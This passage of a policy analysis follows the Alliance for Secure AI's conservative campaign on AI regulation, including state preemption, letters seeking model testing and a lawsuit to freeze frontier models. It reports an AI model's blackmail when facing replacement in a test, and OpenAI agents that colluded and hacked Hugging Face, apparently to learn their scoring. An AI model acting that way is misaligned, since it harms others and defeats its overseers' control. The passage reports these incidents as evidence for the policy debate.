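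That September the Alliance also criticised Meta and OpenAI for failing to prevent harm to children, and it opposed Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations while they develop products. A company that has failed to protect children is a poor candidate for such an exemption. The child-safety argument is more relevant, though, to the dispute over whether Congress should override the states, because there were few federal rules on AI to be exempt from and wrongful-death suits like the Raines' rest mostly on state law.

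No court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegations, and one death can't show how often chatbots endanger teenagers. But the argument for requiring chatbots to direct suicidal children to help holds even if such cases are rare, because the requirement costs a company little and might prevent a child's death. The case for broad rules on AI and employment is weaker because it depends much more on how many jobs AI destroys and who loses them.

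Republicans in state government were already making similar arguments. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said the country had let social media companies damage children's mental health and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, helped pass a ban on using AI to make sexually explicit content featuring children. DeSantis promised a "robust package" of state AI policies in November 2025, and the following June the Alliance praised AI safety measures proposed in Florida. Supporting a Republican state is useful to the Alliance because it makes it harder for opponents to dismiss state regulation of AI as a project of California Democrats.

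### From the moratorium to a federal floor

Congress could almost certainly override most state AI laws. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states and makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and AI companies sell their products nationwide. Conservatives who object say Congress shouldn't override these laws, because voters can more easily hold a nearby government to account, and because states can try different rules and copy the ones that work.

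The Alliance opposed Cruz's proposed moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for several years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from Trump's budget bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed. In November Trump and his officials tried again, urging Congress to preempt state laws even if that meant adding the measure to a defence bill, according to *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. The White House also floated an executive order that would direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

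In December, Trump signed an order, which the Alliance also opposed. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration could only pressure states, for example through lawsuits, while it waited for Congress. In March 2026, it released a framework for national legislation. The Alliance does not object to national legislation as such. In an op-ed mainly about China, Steinhauser asked Trump to work with Congress on a framework "that actually works for America" and doesn't give Big Tech unlimited power.

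In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, unveiled a draft bill that would preempt state laws. The Alliance became more specific in response, calling instead for a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. For example, Congress might require every chatbot to have basic protections for minors, and Utah or Florida could then add parental controls. Full preemption would prevent states from going beyond the federal rule.

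### The conservative case for one national standard

Trump made the economic argument in a post that November, writing that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Major Growth Engine". He called for one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes and said that China would otherwise catch up. In May 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House mostly saw "keeping regulation light and knocking down most state-level AI laws" as the way to win the AI race. Technology investors on the right had argued that resisting regulation was "an inherently conservative stance", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026).

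The patchwork argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. A company generally releases the same model everywhere, so if states adopt different definitions, deadlines and reporting rules, it has to satisfy all of them. Google can pay lawyers to do that more easily than a startup can. Companies may also apply the strictest state's rule across the country because it is simpler, and Texans could then live under a rule that Californians chose. In the December order, Trump singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to produce false results. A conservative who believes in self-government could reasonably want Congress to stop Colorado from setting rules for Texas.

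Steinhauser's reply in November was partly an attack on motives. He told The Washington Post that Trump was under pressure from a "small cabal of tech bros" who stood to make hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a single standard is a bad idea. A better reply is that Congress still has no national standard to replace the state laws.

The patchwork of state laws was also doing no visible damage by November 2025. Legislators had proposed AI laws in every state and enacted them in many, both Republican and Democratic. The Washington Post's examples include whistleblower protections in California, a Texas ban on governments using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, and an Ohio provision against marrying an AI system. A company could obey all of these at once. While states passed such laws, AI investment was propping up economic growth, and technology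 stocks had recently reached record highs. Supporters of preemption can answer that the expensive laws are still to come, and they may be right.

Competition with China is a convincing argument against some state laws but not others. A rule that delayed the release of the most capable models might affect the race, but a rule about what chatbots may say to 14-year-olds almost certainly wouldn't. Congress could therefore regulate frontier models itself and leave children's safety to the states. Trump moved some way towards this in December by exempting child-safety laws from the preemption he wanted Congress to enact. That exemption makes it harder for the Alliance to use children's safety as an argument against preemption in general.

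A federal floor wouldn't solve the patchwork problem either. Any state could still add requirements, and the strictest state could still in effect set the rules for the whole country. A floor would also bind a state that wanted no AI rules, so supporting one isn't purely a states' rights position. The Alliance would find it difficult to decide whether to accept a strong national standard that states could not exceed, and asking for a floor lets it avoid that choice. Many companies would probably prefer such a standard to 50 sets of rules, and it might protect more people than a weak floor would.

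### "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this"

Steinhauser said this to The Washington Post in November 2025 when discussing Trump's closeness to the technology industry. Some prominent Republicans fit the description, including Hawley, DeSantis and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. All three had warned about the AI boom, and DeSantis likened preemption to pandemic mask mandates. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that some of Trump's more prominent MAGA allies saw unrestrained AI as an obstacle to the "golden age" he had promised. In May 2026 more than 60 of his allies signed a letter asking him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release.

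This is mostly evidence about politicians and activists. Steinhauser and Bannon both signed the May letter, and Axios called the signatories "a vocal faction" of the base. Ordinary Republicans were less settled. In the September 2026 poll of likely voters, fewer than half of them approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, so most were "not for this", but most of those who didn't approve were unsure rather than opposed. The question also covered AI policy in general, and many respondents had probably never thought about preemption.

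Steinhauser's remark also implies that MAGA's views on AI are independent of Trump's. But loyalty to Trump is much of what holds the movement together, and many of the undecided may adopt his position once they learn it. This is partly why the argument about states is useful to the Alliance. A Republican governor who opposes preemption can claim to be defending the state's own laws, which is much safer than claiming that the president is wrong about AI.

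## Superintelligence and loss of control: from open letters to a lawsuit

Trump has called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, so a Republican who warns about losing control of AI has to contradict him more openly than one who defends a state law. In 2025 the Alliance mostly avoided asking conservatives to do that. By November 2026 it was asking a court to stop five companies from developing new models, partly because people might permanently lose control of those models.

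### From laboratory tests to a real break-in

Steinhauser talked about loss of control in 2025, though not in his op-ed for Townhall. He told International Business Times that anyone building something more intelligent than people had better be able to keep it "aligned with human values", meaning that it pursues the goals people want. "And right now, we don't know that we can," he added. This is a modest claim, since it requires only that nobody has a reliable method, which was true then and still is.

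Making people take the danger seriously was harder. NBC 5 Dallas-Fort Worth headlined its 2025 report on the group "Straight out of science fiction", according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Steinhauser, however, insisted in his interview that "This is not science fiction". The best evidence at the time came from companies' tests in invented situations, where some models deceived or threatened people. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. A sceptic could reasonably answer that the engineers had set up the situation and nobody got hurt.

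That answer became much weaker on 21 July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. The agents were trying to do well on a test, so the incident does little to show that AI will kill everyone. But it is good evidence for Steinhauser's more modest claim, because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company and failed to prevent it.

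AEI, a conservative think tank, made one of the better arguments for new rules when it pointed out that the break-in would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

On 30 July Steinhauser and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, led a letter asking Trump to investigate the incident with independent auditors. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," they wrote in the letter, which Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), posted online. They also thanked Trump for his work on AI risks, credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, and argued that safeguards could preserve American leadership in AI. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

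### The May and September letters

The Alliance backed other letters that year, including one mostly from the right and one mostly from consumer and safety groups. Humans First, the conservative group that The Dossier had accused of astroturfing, organised the first and sent it to Trump in mid-May. Its 60-odd signatories included about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The second went to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the text, which 20 organisations signed, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen.

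| | To Trump, May 2026 | To Senate leaders, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Executive order | Legislation |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Mandatory and independent, for AI development as well as finished models |
| Government's role | Approve potentially dangerous frontier models | Set binding, enforceable standards |
| Main dangers | Bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure, manipulation of financial markets | Models that escape human oversight; "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" |
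| Charge against the companies | "Unelected elites" experiment on the public | They are not open about loss-of-control incidents |

Both groups of signatories wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models and thought the companies could not police themselves. The September letter also asked for minimum federal standards, which an executive order could not have created.

The letter from Trump's allies would have given Washington more power in one respect than the proposals from consumer and safety groups. Its signatories wanted the government to approve models, which amounts to a licensing system. The groups asked for government standards and independent audits, and a law could provide both without letting an official veto each release.

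The reasons differ more than the demands. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the May letter's comparison of AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* adds the complaint that some firms had discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. The signatories also appealed to "America First" and to the safety of children and workers. Most of these examples concern people misusing AI or selling it to the wrong people, whereas in September the signatories wrote about AI systems that act on their own.

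A test before public release might catch a model that can design a pathogen, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they escaped. The September request to scrutinise AI development as well as finished models addresses that problem.

Timing explains some of the difference, since Humans First wrote its letter two months before the break-in. But the July letter to Trump, written after the break-in, still relied mainly on national security, so the audience probably mattered too. This tailoring is easier to defend than the Townhall op-ed's, because fears of bioweapons and of escaped agents both support compulsory testing. Three organisations were comfortable with both versions. The Alliance, the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns against extreme risks from technology) and the Institute for Family Studies signed in September,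 and a senior figure from each had signed in May.

Trump did not do what the May letter asked. News Times' *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* (2026) reported that on 21 May he abandoned plans to sign even a voluntary order. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, blamed technology companies for building "a moat around the White House" and kept praising Trump. On 2 June he signed an order that lets the government review new models for up to 30 days before launch if the company agrees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed federal testing but wanted the government to be able to block a release.

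### The lawsuit of November 2026

The Alliance went well beyond testing on 12 November, when it joined Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXSI, in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

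They rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can take a violation of some other law and ask a judge to order the company to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
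- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim looks strongest, since breaking into computers is already illegal and OpenAI has admitted that its models did it. No statute forbids developing AGI, so that claim looks weakest. The plaintiffs try to address this by arguing that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. California defines a nuisance broadly enough to include things that injure health or interfere with people's use of their property. A typical nuisance is something like a factory that poisons a river. A court can stop a nuisance before the damage happens, but it generally wants good evidence that the damage is coming, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

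Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is statements by the companies' executives. The complaint quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been half joking. These remarks help show that the companies knew about the danger. But they are personal guesses, like Musk's 20% in the Alliance's first ad, and they don't establish that any particular practice broke the law.

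The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property. According to Swenson, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, as long as the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The argument may be awkward for the Alliance, which exists to warn people about AI and would presumably have spent its money on that anyway. Even if the plaintiffs win, the judge could order something much narrower than a freeze, such as better containment during tests.

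Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November, the day after the filing.

### Selling the suit to conservatives

The suit looks bad to a suspicious Republican. Matthew Platkin, who filed it, was attorney general of New Jersey under a Democratic governor. Public Citizen campaigns for Medicare for All and against what it calls a bloated Pentagon budget. The website that carries its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also has a passage accusing Trump of serving "only himself and his billionaire allies" on trade. The plaintiffs sued nine days after an election in which Democrats won back Congress. They chose a court in San Francisco, so a California judge applying California law could decide what AI Texans get to use.

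Neither Swenson nor Bot Mutiny quotes a separate appeal from the Alliance to conservatives. But the joint complaint's argument that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable could appeal to them. Many conservatives accept that a company should answer in court for the damage it causes, and some prefer lawsuits to a new federal agency.

Steinhauser could mount a better defence by citing Florida's example. In June 2026 the state's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. His complaint relies partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which closely resembles section 17200. Three months later the state requested a court order requiring independent oversight of any new OpenAI model during development. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after that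 request and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, but a Republican official had asked for something similar two months before the Alliance did. The main difference is that Florida would let development continue under supervision.

A few on the populist right had already gone further than Uthmeier. In October 2025, Bannon joined a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built "safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Alliance's request for a freeze was therefore unusual on the right but not unprecedented.

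### Whether a slowdown hands China the lead

For many conservatives, China is the main reason to reject any slowdown. *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised the June order for keeping tests voluntary and said that America must achieve "complete AI dominance". In March, a conservative coalition letter published by Independent Women (2026) had warned that a "fear-based approach" would undermine that aim. These conservatives reason that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, and that because American rules do not bind Chinese companies, a long enough American pause would hand that power to a dictatorship.

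Steinhauser argues that the United States and China should both stop, and he called for an agreement between them in Politico on 14 September 2026. If neither government could control a superintelligent system, neither would gain by building it first, and each would have a selfish reason to accept a limit that also bound the other. The argument has some support on the right. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to negotiate a strong agreement with Xi Jinping because reckless competition was making loss of control more likely.

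Whether this works depends on whether China's leaders also think they might lose control, and on whether each side could catch the other cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide and need enormous numbers of chips, which would help inspectors, but better training methods are much easier to conceal. In Goddard's *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a former Trump official said, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI."

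Three days later the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. So talks were possible, but their purpose may be much narrower than Steinhauser's. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* backed negotiations with China and stressed the need to keep dangerous models from terrorists, which both countries could do while still racing each other.

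The lawsuit could also make the proposed agreement harder to reach. A court order would stop American companies before China had promised anything, so Trump would have less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. A conservative could consistently support Steinhauser's agreement and oppose his lawsuit.

### Big government and protected incumbents

Federal vetting worries some conservatives who are as hostile to Big Tech as Steinhauser. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, made their case in The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). He granted that bioweapons and cyberattacks were legitimate concerns. But he argued that because people increasingly get their information through AI, an agency that can refuse to approve a model has power over speech, and the next administration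 inherits that power. He pointed to the IRS's targeting of Tea Party groups, which a government inspector exposed in 2013, and to errors in the FBI's applications to monitor a Trump campaign associate.

The tax example should matter to Steinhauser, who organised for the Tea Party. The same inspector's office reported in 2017 that the agency had also singled out left-wing groups, which makes the episode less partisan than Maginnis suggests but not much more reassuring. His objection applies most strongly to the May letter, because "government approval" leaves so much to officials, and less to a published test of whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Maginnis offers principles such as transparency and local influence, but no way to stop a dangerous model.

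The Alliance has partly accepted this worry. By August the administration had finished the rules for its voluntary reviews but kept them secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits. On 9 September the Alliance and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the rules, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which both favour free markets and small government. They warned that officials could use the process to deny the public access to a model. They also wanted America to keep its lead over China, which a freeze would put at risk two months later.

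The same letter contains the Alliance's best reply to the charge that safety rules protect the largest companies. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported that critics suspected the safety push was meant to sideline American companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The September signatories agreed that secret rules shared only with the biggest firms could "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. A lawsuit against five of the richest AI developers also counts against the charge.

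Publishing the rules wouldn't remove the problem, though. Audits, like a patchwork of state laws, are harder on startups than on Google, so the rules would have to exempt models too weak to be dangerous. Open models also have defensive uses. According to AEI, when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* mentions that the company reportedly turned to an open model that it ran itself. Rules that drove such models off the market could leave victims of future attacks worse off.

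### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).

Nothing links this change to the Alliance. In the meantime, the heads of the AI companies had asked for a slowdown and polls had shown widespread alarm, and either could have influenced him. In February, when the administration first seemed to be softening, Steinhauser himself told The New York Times that the political winds had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing", a remark quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at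 Purdue University, told WCBM that the May letter might not change anything by itself, though he expected continued advocacy to have some influence.

The change was also smaller than the two quotations suggest. Trump had said in May that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", so "hoax" may have been the exception. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). The reviews he authorised in June are a guardrail of sorts, though any company can decline them.
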